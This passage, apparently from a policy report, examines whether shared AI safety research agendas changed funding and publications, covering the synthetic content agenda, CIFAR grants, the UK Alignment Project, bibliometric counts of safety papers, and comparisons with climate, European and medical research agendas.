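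The members did not rank these areas and wrote that there was "little consensus on what research areas to prioritise". They promised to use the agenda as a reference when planning their work, but it does not bind them. The July text contains no budget and does not mention the money pledged for the agenda.

All of the Network's ten members except the United States support the text. The United States had made synthetic content a priority in 2024, called for the research and announced the pledges. American representatives attended the Vancouver meeting where the members discussed the agenda, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Neither the agenda nor the department's account of the meeting explains why the United States is not among the supporters. The American institute had received its new name and mandate a month before, and synthetic content was not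 among its new tasks.

### Canada copies two questions

The clearest sign that the Network's agenda influenced a grant programme comes from Canada, which had pledged nothing in 2024. In October 2025 CIFAR, the research organisation that runs the Canadian institute's grants, invited social scientists and humanities scholars to apply for up to C$70,000 a year for two years. CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) links to the agenda and repeats two of its questions almost word for word: how synthetic content is spreading, and how people are using the methods that reveal its origin.

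This is better evidence of influence than a press release because the agenda's wording appears in a document that researchers had to respond to. But the influence was small. The two questions are two of the call's 20 bullet points, and most of the others concern ethics, governance or the wider effects of AI. Applicants had to explain how their projects addressed the institute's priority areas, the first of which was synthetic content. Reviewers scored proposals on originality, social impact, feasibility and the quality of the team, with no separate marks for the subject.

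CIFAR had expected to fund up to six projects but chose eight, for a total of more than C$1 million (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). Each project could receive at most C$140,000, so most of the eight must have received close to that amount. It is unclear how much of the money went to synthetic content.

A separate Canadian project is easier to classify. CIFAR gave C$700,000 over two years to a team working to protect courts from fake evidence (Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*). That is about twice the Omidyar pledge after converting currencies. Courts are the kind of high-risk setting in which the agenda called for research on how people interpret detection tools.

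The direction of influence is unclear. Canada helped lead the agenda, so Canadian officials could have written their existing interests into the Network's text and then funded them at home. The money also came from a programme the Canadian government had budgeted for in 2024, so the agenda probably did not increase the total, though it may have influenced what some of the money was for.

### A fund with 16 backers

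The Alignment Project funds research on AI alignment, which means making AI systems behave as intended. The British government launched it on 30 July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026, more backers had joined and the total was £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

| Kind of backer | At the launch, July 2025 | Joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
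| Government bodies | UK AI Security Institute, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA (a British agency for high-risk research), Canadian AI Safety Institute | Australian AI Safety Institute |
| Companies | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Charities, research organisations and investors | CIFAR, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

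The backers vary more in type than in nationality. Only three governments take part, all members of the Network. No American government body is involved, although the White House had called for similar funding a week before the launch, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

OpenAI's £5.6 million makes up about a fifth of the total. CIFAR gave C$1 million. The announcements do not break down the rest, so outsiders can't tell how much British taxpayers contributed or whether any of the original backers increased their share. Some of the support comes as cloud computing credits rather than cash, which researchers can receive as part of their grants.

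The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in thirteen of all applications. The winners come from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If they used the full £27 million, the average was £450,000, and the original £15 million would have paid for only about 33 projects of that size. The additional backers may therefore have let the fund accept many more good proposals, particularly as researchers had submitted their first applications by September 2025, months before the government announced the extra money.

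The funded projects cover an unusual range of subjects for a government office that tests chatbots. Economists at Yale and MIT, for example, are studying how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. They also want to know what happens when designers control what a system remembers and forgets, which is impossible with people. Physicists at Stanford are working on a training method whose results would be easier to predict.

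### Who chose the questions and the winners?

The AI Security Institute and its collaborators wrote separate questions for each discipline, based on two broad aims. These were to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things and to design systems that do not attempt them. They admitted that some subjects had more detail, mostly because they had already worked on those. For further ideas, they pointed applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI. Proposals that fitted the two aims were welcome even if they answered none of the listed questions.

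The project had many funders, but its agenda came mainly from one of them. The others could influence it through the advisory board, whose members "guide the direction and research focus" of the project, according to UK AISI. They include Bengio, Zico Kolter (who sits on OpenAI's board) and a researcher at Google DeepMind. The Network's members negotiated the research questions on synthetic content, but no group of governments did so for this project.

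The British institute also had a large part in choosing the winners. According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, every proposal first had to pass a check for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. Each shortlisted team then spent about four weeks improving its proposal with a "research sponsor" assigned by the fund. A panel without those sponsors assessed the final versions.

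One of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, for an AI system designed to be honest about how reliable its information is. Bengio advises the fund. There is no evidence that he helped to select his own organisation, and few people know the subject better. But the description of the selection process does not explain how the fund deals with such conflicts of interest.

The joint fund is also not fully pooled, because each funder could score applications by its own criteria and set its own grant terms. CIFAR's money went to four projects in Canada, which receive up to C$165,000 a year each (Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Canadian taxpayers therefore paid for Canadian research that had gone through a British-led process. This is politically much easier than sending the money abroad, but it means the fund could not allocate all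 its money to the best proposals regardless of country.

### The second round that did not open

In February 2026 the British government said a second round was due to open that summer. By August, however, the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", according to the fund's website, though it expected to offer other academic grants (UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*). No new date seems to have followed. The extra money the government announced for the institute in October was for testing and standards.

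The institute gave no reason on the website. One possible reason is that it had lost some of the people who ran the first round. In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, and other members of its alignment team announced that they were leaving to start Resolution, a non-profit research organisation based mainly in California. The timing fits, but neither organisation has publicly linked the departures to the missing round. Ministers may equally have changed their priorities, or the backers may have wanted to see results before paying again.

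The first round is still under way. The fund expected most projects to last between six months and two years, and it normally pays researchers monthly for work already done, provided they meet agreed milestones. Some of the £27 million would therefore still have been unpaid in late 2026. The fund can stop paying for a project that makes no progress, which gives it more control than the Network gets from a press release.

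### Would they have paid for this research anyway?

Additionality involves two questions: whether researchers would have done the work without the grant, and whether funders would have spent the money the same way without a shared agenda. A grant can be essential to the researcher even if the funder would have made it without a shared agenda.

The number of applications to the Alignment Project suggests that many researchers wanted to do alignment work and lacked the money. But applying for a grant takes little effort, and some of the winners may have had other offers. The 41 teams that were shortlisted but not funded would be a good comparison. If most of them went ahead with other funding, the 60 winners might have done so too. Nobody appears to have published what happened to those 41 teams.

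The British institute has asked about this directly in another programme, the Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project. The fund is for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to UK AISI's *Grants*. Applicants will say they need the money, so the condition proves little, but it makes them explain why. The Alignment Project's five published criteria contain no such condition.

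The fund's effect depends on the funder. Britain would very probably have paid for some safety research anyway, since the institute had already chosen 20 projects for a programme on risks to society before the Alignment Project began. ARIA had its own, larger programme. The Canadian institute had a research budget and named alignment among its priorities. For these bodies, the fund may have changed which projects they supported more than how much they spent.

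OpenAI's contribution is more likely to be additional money. The company joined a programme that was already running, with questions it had not written and applicants it had not invited. Mia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said the hardest problems needed independent teams that test different assumptions, which is a reason to pay into someone else's fund instead of hiring more staff. Without the programme, though, OpenAI might have given the same amount to outside researchers in some other way.

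The evidence that the agenda brought in new money is weaker for synthetic content. USAID already had a policy on responsible AI, the AI Safety Fund already had money, and Australia may have had an earlier programme. South Korea's pledge was larger and ran for four years, and the Knight Foundation explicitly tied its $3 million to the agenda. These two could account for most of any real increase, but their spending is hard to trace. The agenda did demonstrably change the wording of two calls for proposals, including the AI Safety Fund's, which changed before the agenda was public.

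### One pot or six promises

The two cases differ most clearly in what outsiders can check. The Alignment Project published a list of winners. To find out whether the six pledges led to research, an outsider would have to ask six organisations, one of which no longer exists, in three countries.

When funders pool their money, one group decides what counts as relevant. The Alignment Project, for example, would have rejected a proposal that wasn't about alignment at its first check. The six funders of the synthetic content agenda each interpreted it for themselves. The AI Safety Fund acted as if the agenda included biosecurity and agents, and nobody in the Network could object.

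A shared fund can also make it easier to raise money from others. The British government could show potential backers hundreds of applications that it could not yet afford. That may be part of why the total grew by £12 million, while the synthetic content pledges do not seem to have attracted anyone else after the first day. A shared fund also slightly reduces the temptation to free ride, because a company or government that stays out will be missing from the published list of backers.

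When funders make separate promises, one can fail without affecting the others. South Korea's money was not affected when USAID closed. The Alignment Project, by contrast, depends on the British institute to write the questions, run the competition and supervise the grants, so when the institute decided against a similar programme in 2026, the other 15 backers had no second round to fund. They could start one themselves, but they would have to replace the institute's staff and procedures.

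The two cases also differ in ways unrelated to whether the money was pooled. AI companies have a commercial interest in alignment because customers want systems that follow instructions, whereas better detection of fake images mostly benefits other people. The American government also turned away from much of the Network's original agenda within weeks of the pledges. A pooled fund for synthetic content might have done no better if USAID had been its largest backer.

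### How large are these sums?

Neither programme is large by the standards of current safety funding. The table converts the British sums at the rate Transformer used in July 2025.

| Funding | Amount | Who decided what it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic content pledges, first year | $11.27 million | Six funders, citing the Network's outline |
| AI Safety Fund, since 2023 | Over $10 million | A fund backed by companies and charities |
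| Open Philanthropy's grants for technical alignment and oversight, 2024 | About $12 million | One foundation |
| Cooperative AI Foundation's fund for multi-agent safety, 2026 | $10 million | One foundation |
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million (about $36 million) | Mainly the British institute |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, announced in 2024 | £59 million ($79 million) | One British agency |
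| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, 2026 | Up to $160 million | One foundation and one non-profit |

The amounts are not strictly comparable, because some cover a single year and others several, and a few include computing as well as cash. But the differences between the amounts are too large for this to matter much.

When the Alignment Project began, its £15 million was a substantial addition to the field, more than Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder, had spent on technical alignment in the previous year. Within twelve months, in July 2026, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) promised a single organisation, Resolution, $108 million, plus another $52 million if it hires enough people and needs the computing power. That is more than four times the Alignment Project's whole first round. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes the foundation's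 chief executive, Alexander Berger, as calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

Resolution's grant also came much faster. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, while the Alignment Project took almost seven months to get from its launch to its list of winners. A foundation that trusts a few researchers does not have to write a call, compare 800 proposals or satisfy 16 backers. But it relies heavily on its own judgement, and if Resolution's approach is wrong, a great deal of money will have gone into it. The Alignment Project spread its risk more widely, dividing a quarter as much money among 60 teams.

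The British programme may have contributed indirectly to the larger grant. Resolution's founders include people from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a small non-profit that uses pure mathematics to study how AI systems learn. They wrote that having worked together was one of the main reasons they joined forces. Resolution also has a small budget for outside research, so it could fund a few of the people who had hoped to apply for the second round.

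Other funding has gone to topics on the shared lists but has no clear connection to the lists themselves. The Cooperative AI Foundation's $10 million Fund for Multi-Agent Safety pays for research on what happens when many AI agents with different owners interact. The 2026 Singapore Consensus has a new section on the same problem. But the foundation cites research going back to 2021, four years before the first Consensus, to explain its interest, and its purpose is to study cooperation between AI systems. Crediting the Consensus with all money spent on its topics would wrongly include this $10 million.

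Charities are now funding research on international cooperation itself. In autumn 2026 the Astralis Foundation offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, including by helping those two coordinate (Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*). The offer is nearly as large as the six funders' first-year pledge for the Network's only published research agenda that has funding.

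## Has AI safety research moved towards the shared priorities?

Researchers publish far more on AI safety than they did in 2023, including on many topics in the shared agendas. But the steepest rise came before the Singapore Consensus or the Network's agenda on synthetic content existed. A few documents show that an agenda influenced individual pieces of writing, but they don't show that it changed the direction of the field as a whole.

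### Four ways to count

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the count with the most recent papers, covers three large machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It reports that safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 (9 papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers), even though the 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) covers ten conferences, three of them on ethics and society, and reports a rise from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

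In both counts, the share was 1.5% in 2023 and about 4% in 2024. This agreement is only limited evidence that the figures are accurate, because both studies sorted papers into nearly the same four classes (safety, ethics, reliability and everything else) and used a DeepSeek language model to read the titles and abstracts. If DeepSeek's models misjudge some type of paper, both counts are probably wrong in the same direction.

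In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched the papers of twelve conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model check the matches.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, searched far beyond conferences. It trained a model to find anything commonly linked to AI safety in a database of hundreds of millions of articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023, with growth of 312% over the period.

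| Count | Where it looked | What it included as safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, 2018–2023 | Articles with English titles and abstracts | Almost anything linked to safety or security | About 45,000 articles, 2% of AI research |
| Roytburg and Miller, 2020–2025 | 12 conferences, 102,329 papers | Papers that matched safety terms and passed a check | 2,874 safety papers (2.8%), plus 609 that mix safety and ethics |
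| Silva, 2020–2025 | 10 conferences, 69,290 papers | Misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk | 2,182 papers (3.1%) |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, 2019–2026 | 3 conferences, 55,794 papers | Much the same as Silva | 2,328 papers (4.2%) |

ETO uses the broadest definition and counts by far the most papers, but it finds the smallest share because it compares them with all AI research, including a great deal of work from outside these conferences. Saying that safety makes up 2% or 8% of AI research means little without specifying which research.

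### How much depends on the definition

Silva checked the new classification against Roytburg and Miller's, using papers that appear in both studies. Roytburg and Miller had classed 1,882 of these papers as safety. Silva's method kept 27% of them in that class and moved 31% to reliability, 32% to general machine learning and 10% to ethics. The two methods agreed on 81% of ethics papers.

The main reason is that Roytburg and Miller include robustness, such as whether an image-recognition system copes with unusual pictures. Silva, like the Singapore group, leaves this out for narrow systems. Neither choice is wrong, but a government could reach different conclusions about whether "safety research" had doubled depending on which it used.

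Even under a single definition, the results also depend on how borderline papers are classified. Silva had a second language model repeat part of the work. The two models agreed on 98% of papers in the first screening, which selected papers for a closer look, but on only 85% when deciding whether safety or ethics was a main aim. Most papers passed that second test, so the models would often have agreed by chance. The upward trend is more reliable than the exact numbers, since the looser first screening shows the same rise.

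The bigger problem is that these definitions leave out some of the shared priorities. Neither of the two newest counts has a safety category for synthetic content. Silva's closest categories are copyright, consent and provenance (190 papers) and misinformation (187 papers), both under ethics. If the Network's agenda had doubled the research on watermarks, the headline figures for safety might not have changed. Research on AI's environmental impact, one of the gaps identified by the UN Panel, also falls under ethics, where Silva found just 33 papers on environmental and societal impact combined.

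The same applies to bias. None of the 2,182 papers that Silva classed as safety research names Black communities, and only eight mention race. Silva acknowledges that this is partly a result of the definition, which puts most research on social bias in the ethics class. In a separate check that did not depend on the classes, only three of 254 papers that focus on race describe racial harm in the language of safety.

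Canada, Japan and India treat bias as part of safety, and much of the research they want therefore comes from people who would not call themselves safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller found that safety and ethics researchers seldom work together. About 83% of collaborations stay within one field or the other, and 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields.

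### What the papers are about

The table compares some topics in the three-conference count with their place in the shared lists.

| Topic | Papers, 2019–2026 | Place in the shared lists |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | In the Singapore Consensus, which calls its practical value unclear |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Central to the British and American institutes |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | A new section in the 2026 Consensus |
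| Model organisms | 5 | A section in the 2025 Consensus, none in 2026 |
| Biological risk | 3 | One of the misuse risks the 2026 Consensus stresses |

The most popular topic is therefore one that the Singapore group had doubts about, while some of the dangers that most worry governments hardly appear in the research. Silva found the same pattern. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, dealt with dangerous-capability evaluations, biological risk, scheming and deception, or control (in the narrow sense of containing a model that may be working against its users). Silva sees this as a gap between the field's public case, which rests on the risk of catastrophe, and the research it publishes.

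A less damning explanation is that national institutes and companies publish many of their dangerous-capability tests in their own reports or keep them secret. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* does not count preprints, reports and blog posts, which it warns are a large part of safety work. It also assigns each paper only one main topic, so an attempt to trick a model into describing a pathogen may count only as red-teaming. Conference papers therefore reflect academic research well but miss much of the institutes' work.

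The mix of AI safety research has shifted in a direction the institutes would welcome. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of safety papers on topics Silva groups under understanding models fell from 56% to 33%, while the share on attacking, testing and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. The 2020 figures are based on 34 papers. Silva links the change to the spread of chat models, which researchers could attack and had reason to defend.

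### Which countries, and who writes with whom?

ETO's *AI safety* counts articles by country for 2019–2024. The United States had 11,829, China 6,772, Germany 2,588 and Britain 2,471. Output grew fastest in India, by 1,481%, and China, by 365%, and slowest in the United States, by 66%. India and China are outside the Network. The Network began only in the last weeks of this period, so it can hardly explain these figures, but any later comparison of members with non-members will have to allow for the faster growth some non-members already had.

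The American share also shows how fragile such data are. ETO put it at 30% for 2018–2023 and 21% for 2019–2024. Thirty per cent of 45,000 articles is about 13,500, more than the American total for the later period, even though that period replaces a year of low output with one of high output. The drop probably reflects a change in how ETO counts articles rather than a loss of interest among American researchers.

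Chinese researchers have also published much more on the risks of the most advanced models. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month in the six months before the report. Concordia counted around 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Monthly counts can vary, but not enough to explain the whole increase.

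In 2024, a year before the first Singapore Consensus, Concordia already reported growing Chinese work on misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and on whether models seek power. Some of the people who track or carry out Chinese safety research also helped to produce the Consensus. Concordia's staff helped to run the secretariat for the 2026 edition, so its idea of safety research probably resembles the one in the document. Shanghai AI Lab co-authored roughly one in ten of the Chinese papers, and Bengio and colleagues credit at least four of its researchers as contributors to the Consensus. If the lab publishes more on a listed topic, that could be because its researchers are following the Consensus or because they added their existing plans to it.

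The available figures on cross-border authorship are too old or cover the wrong subject. Bucknall and colleagues report that most American safety papers had no foreign co-author, and that China was the Americans' most frequent foreign partner. Their data stop before 2023, so they predate the first national institutes.

Co-authorship follows a different pattern in bias research. *Whose fairness?* (2026) found 389 papers with American authors, of which 29 had British co-authors, 17 Canadian, 14 German and 13 Chinese. The countries Americans work with evidently vary by subject, so a rise in American papers with British co-authors could simply mean that more people had started to study bias.

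The Network's joint tests led to several papers by staff from different countries, which would not have been written otherwise. These papers are the clearest case of coordination adding to the literature, but they are very few compared with the 744 safety papers that the three conferences accepted in 2025.

### When does a citation show influence?

A researcher can cite an agenda because it suggested the topic, or because the introduction needs a respectable reference. Silva's paper contains several kinds of citation. It cites the American announcement of the Network's launch as one example of the turn towards catastrophic risk, and the International AI Safety Report for a broader definition of risk, which Silva decided not to use. It takes its definition of safety and its list of safety topics partly from the first Singapore Consensus.

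That last use is real influence, since a different list would have produced different numbers. But while the Consensus influenced how Silva measured the field, the choice of subject came from Black studies and leads to sharp criticism of the field. A program that searched for papers citing the Consensus would still count this paper as a success for the Consensus.

The expert survey that ranked research areas mentions the Consensus, but nothing suggests that the Consensus influenced it.

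Shared wording is better evidence of influence when it reaches researchers before they choose a topic. The Canadian grant call that repeated two questions from the synthetic content agenda is a small example. Institute plans are harder to interpret. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* drew on the British institute's priorities, so a later British plan that resembles the Consensus may just continue the institute's earlier work.

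Acknowledgements, in which researchers thank their funders, are more reliable evidence than citations because they show who paid for the work. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers at the three conferences, while the next most frequently named charity appears in 10. Measuring the effect of an agenda would therefore require separating it from the preferences of this one foundation. Papers funded by the Alignment Project should also be traceable through acknowledgements once its grants have ended.

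### Why growth in a listed topic proves little

People who draft an agenda draw on what they know, including what their colleagues have recently begun to study. Listed topics would therefore tend to grow faster than others even if nobody read the list. New models and incidents also push researchers towards the same topics at the same time. In late 2025, for example, Chinese researchers published more realistic tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. Cyberattacks are on nearly every shared list, but models had also become much better at hacking.

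AI research as a whole is growing too. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that publication sped up after 2015 in every subfield it examined. A topic's share of all papers is therefore more informative than its paper count, but the share can still rise for reasons unrelated to any agenda.

Safety's share of papers at the three conferences rose by 2.7 percentage points between 2023 and 2024, before the first Consensus, then by 1.9 points the next year and 2.2 the year after. Authors submit their work months before a conference, so most of the 2025 papers were finished or well under way when the Consensus came out that May. Only the 2026 papers could show much of an effect, and the share did not jump that year.

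Most of the growth also comes from researchers with no obvious link to specialist safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a tracked safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. A public list of priorities may be one of the few ways to reach these researchers, but the figures do not show whether any of them had read one.

### Separating the agenda from the trend

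A fair comparison would set the growth in papers on listed topics against the growth in papers on comparable unlisted topics, a method called difference in differences. Suppose that researchers publish 100 papers on listed topics in the year before an agenda appears and 150 in the year after, while papers on the unlisted topics rise from 100 to 140. This suggests that 40 of the 50 extra papers on listed topics would have appeared anyway, so at most 10 can be attributed to the agenda.

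The answer is right only if listed and unlisted topics would have grown equally without the agenda. If the drafters picked topics that were already gaining 10 more papers a year than the others, the agenda had no effect. The agenda may also have drawn researchers away from unlisted topics. If five of the papers on listed topics came from researchers who switched, both groups would have reached 145 without the agenda. In that case, the agenda moved five papers from unlisted to listed topics and added none to the total.

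The apparent effect of ten papers could also be due to chance. If papers appear independently of each other, the standard error of this comparison is √(100 + 150 + 100 + 140), or about 22 papers, more than twice the effect. Distinguishing an effect of this relative size from chance would require a starting count of roughly 1,900 papers in each group instead of 100. The three conferences accepted fewer than 1,000 safety papers in total in 2025, so the comparison would have to include preprints.

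None of the four counts makes this comparison. Silva's topics would be a poor basis for it because some of them come from the Consensus itself. Comparable topics outside the Consensus are also hard to find because it leaves out so little. The topics that lost their own sections in 2026 may be the best candidates. A researcher could follow model organisms and AI with guaranteed safety for a few years, alongside similar topics that kept their sections.

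The comparison would require the date each paper first appeared and several years of earlier figures, to check whether the groups had been growing at similar rates. The people who sort the papers should not know which topics the agenda listed. Researchers would also need the names of funders and everyone who helped draft the agenda, so that they could repeat the comparison without those people's papers.

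Even then, nobody could tell from the numbers why researchers chose their topics. Finding out would require asking a random sample of authors where their ideas came from, and mentioning the agenda only after they had answered. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* has already published its code and paper-by-paper classifications, so anyone sorting papers could build on that work.

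## What happened when other sciences shared research agendas?

Climate scientists, European research ministries and doctors have tried shared research agendas, and some have checked the results. The agendas seem to have changed research most when someone wanted a specific answer by a fixed date, or when funders ran a joint competition. Agendas with neither had little measurable effect, and disease outbreaks shifted more money than any agenda did. Few of the studies of these agendas had a baseline or a comparison group, so they share many of the weaknesses of the evidence on AI.

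### Half a degree and a deadline

In December 2015, governments meeting in Paris agreed to try to limit global warming to 1.5°C. They also invited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for them, to report in 2018 on the effects of that much warming and how the world could stay within it. The IPCC had little research to assess. Experts who reviewed the science on 1.5°C before the Paris meeting had called it "less robust", according to the IPCC's *Special Report* page. Pidcock (2016), in *Scientists*, reported that most earlier research was on higher levels of warming.

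Like the AI panels, the IPCC reviews research and does not fund it, but it could set deadlines. Researchers who wanted the report to include their work had to submit it to a journal by October 2017 and have it accepted by April 2018, 22 and 28 months after the request. A group at Oxford started a project on the effects of an extra half degree of warming, with collaborators at more than 35 institutions. In The Conversation, a researcher who had helped draft earlier IPCC conclusions wrote that scientists had never done so many independent studies at such short notice.

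That was one participant's impression, but some of the new work can be counted. Climate modellers write scenarios, which describe how energy use, land use and emissions might develop over the century. For the 2018 report, the modellers' association and a research institute worked with the IPCC to collect scenarios from teams around the world. *A new scenario resource for integrated 1.5°C climate change research* (Huppmann, Rogelj and colleagues, 2018) describes the 414 scenarios they received. In 90 of these, warming stayed below 1.5°C or returned to that level by 2100. Researchers had begun several of the underlying studies specifically for the report.

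The IPCC (2018) also cited 15 studies of scenarios stricter than the strictest group in its previous assessment, finished in 2014. One came out in 2015, none in 2016, four in 2017 and ten in 2018. This pattern is consistent with researchers working to a deadline, although a review written in 2018 will also tend to cite recent papers.

Some of this research would have appeared anyway. The number of climate papers rose by 53%, from 10,006 in 2013 to 15,311 in 2018, and climate policy was one of the fastest-growing topics, according to *A large-scale bibliometric analysis of global climate change research* (2021). The IPCC had also begun to focus on lower temperatures before Paris. *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (2022) traces the change to the previous assessment. None of this work compares papers on 1.5°C with papers on other temperatures before and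 after the request, which would be the best test. Still, a general trend does not explain why teams began studies for this particular report, so the request probably caused a good part of the increase in 1.5°C research.

It did so without a dedicated fund. Pidcock found that scientists had trouble getting money in time, which suggests that many redirected existing staff and projects. This may have reduced other research. In the IPCC's sixth assessment, only 14% of the temperatures mentioned were above 2°C, although the world seemed likely to exceed that level. Mentions in a report are a rough measure of research, but they suggest that a shared target can draw attention away from worse outcomes.

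The target came from diplomatic negotiations rather than from scientists, as *A history of the 1.5°C target* (Cointe and Guillemot, 2023) describes. *Taking science by surprise* (Livingston and Rummukainen, 2020) uses the report as an example of the IPCC organising research as well as summarising it. The request was narrow and came from governments that wanted the answer, and many modelling teams had tools they could rerun with a stricter limit. The resulting work mostly added precision. The researcher in The Conversation saw nothing fundamentally new in the report but noted that it could now quantify the difference between 1.5°C and 2°C of warming. For example, half as many people would be exposed to extra water shortages caused by climate change at 1.5°C as at 2°C.

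### Europe's €10 billion

European governments have put far more money into shared agendas. Under joint programming, they have set up ten initiatives, each with its own research agenda, and each country chooses which to join. ERA Portal Austria's *Joint Programming* describes the next challenge as carrying out the agendas and aligning the funding.

The main tool is the joint call, a grant competition that funders from several countries run together. ERA-LEARN, a platform that tracks these partnerships, has recorded more than 900 joint calls since 2004. These calls have funded over 11,000 international projects, with total commitments of more than €10.2 billion, or about half a billion euros a year. Not all of the calls come from the ten initiatives.

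In 2010, European governments coordinated only a tiny share of their research budgets across borders, according to the High Level Group for Joint Programming. A few years later, an ERA-LEARN report called the sums they coordinated remarkable in absolute terms but their share of competitive national funding "much less impressive". Both assessments are old, and the share may have grown since.

The EU used to encourage joint calls by adding its own money to some of them, and national funders still run some joint calls without it. In 2024 they committed more than €205 million to calls by partnerships from the EU's 2014–2020 research programme, and 68% of that, about €140 million, went to additional calls with no EU money. But ten of these partnerships closed that year, leaving 18.

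A joint call turns an agenda into something researchers can apply for, with a budget and a closing date. Joint calls explain the 11,000 projects better than the agendas do, since a call can produce projects on almost any topic. The totals also don't show how much of this research ministries would have funded without the calls. For example, a ministry can use a joint call to fund a Danish laboratory it would have funded anyway, and count the money as aligned.

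### What children with cancer asked for

The James Lind Alliance, a British programme, brings patients, carers and health professionals together in partnerships to agree on research priorities. Each partnership collects questions through a survey, removes those that researchers have already answered, and uses a second survey to cut the rest to 20–30. A workshop then picks the top ten. More than 150 partnerships have published priorities, according to *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom*.

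The programme responded to a real problem. *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) compared the treatments in the partnerships' priority lists with those in trials registered from 2003 to 2012 and found an important mismatch. Most of those trials began before researchers could have read the lists, so the comparison shows why someone might want the lists, but not whether they worked.

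The clearest failure of a shared research agenda comes from childhood cancer. Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance*, obtained data from 30 British funders on 452 studies, worth £113 million, that they had supported between January 2020 and July 2025. The researchers matched each study to one or more of the partnership's 23 questions. The table shows the first six questions.

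| Place on the list | Question | Studies | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How can doctors treat children more effectively and gently? | 365 | £94.2 million |
| 2 | Why do children get cancer, and can anyone prevent it? | 73 | £16.6 million |
| 3 | Do families get the psychological, practical and financial support they need? | 8 | £0.7 million |
| 4 | How can diagnosis and treatment start sooner? | 15 | £2.6 million |
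| 5 | Why do children relapse? | 44 | £9.6 million |
| 6 | How can hospitals be better places for children? | 0 | £0 |

The sixth question, about things like food, toys and visiting hours, was the children's own first choice. Four more of the 23 questions received nothing, including how to make life easier with a Hickman line, a tube that stays in a vein for months. The first question alone attracted studies worth 83% of the money. (Some studies count towards several questions, so the rows add up to more than the total.)

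The first question's success is little evidence that the list influenced funders, because they would almost certainly have paid for cancer treatments without it. The list is also very broad. All 452 studies matched at least one of its 23 questions, so even a funder who had never seen the list would have appeared to follow it.

The figures for dialysis are much lower. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent* found that 17% of published studies, 23% of registered trials and 21% of funded studies addressed the patients' top ten priorities. None of the 70 funded studies dealt with itching or access to transplants, both on the list. The gap between a fifth and 100% probably reflects how specific the two lists are as much as how funders behaved.

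Neither study shows what the lists changed, because neither compares funding before and after. The cancer data begin in 2020, when the partnership was still collecting questions, so some of the grants predate the finished list. One researcher classified all the studies and a second checked a fifth of them, agreeing in 88% of cases. A question with no research funding may also have received attention outside research, since a hospital can, for example, buy better food without a study.

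Even so, the result fits what people involved in these partnerships have said. *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* (Staley, Crowe and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 20 people who knew about 25 partnerships. They said that publishing a list of priorities was seldom enough, because someone still had to turn each broad topic into a question a researcher could answer and then find a funder whose remit it suited. Working with funders on calls for particular topics helped more than inviting them to meetings beforehand.

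Staley and colleagues also describe a partnership on Lyme disease, whose chronic form is medically disputed. No clinical researchers would join its steering group, and seven years later nobody in Britain had researched its priorities. The evaluators had supported such partnerships themselves, which could have made them too generous, but they reported this failure plainly.

The cancer funders may have left gaps because each was satisfied with its own work. When 16 of them met after the list was finished, they thought they were mostly funding what they should. Bish and colleagues wondered whether the funders assumed that someone else was paying for the remaining questions. Funders can easily assume this when an agenda doesn't assign questions to anyone.

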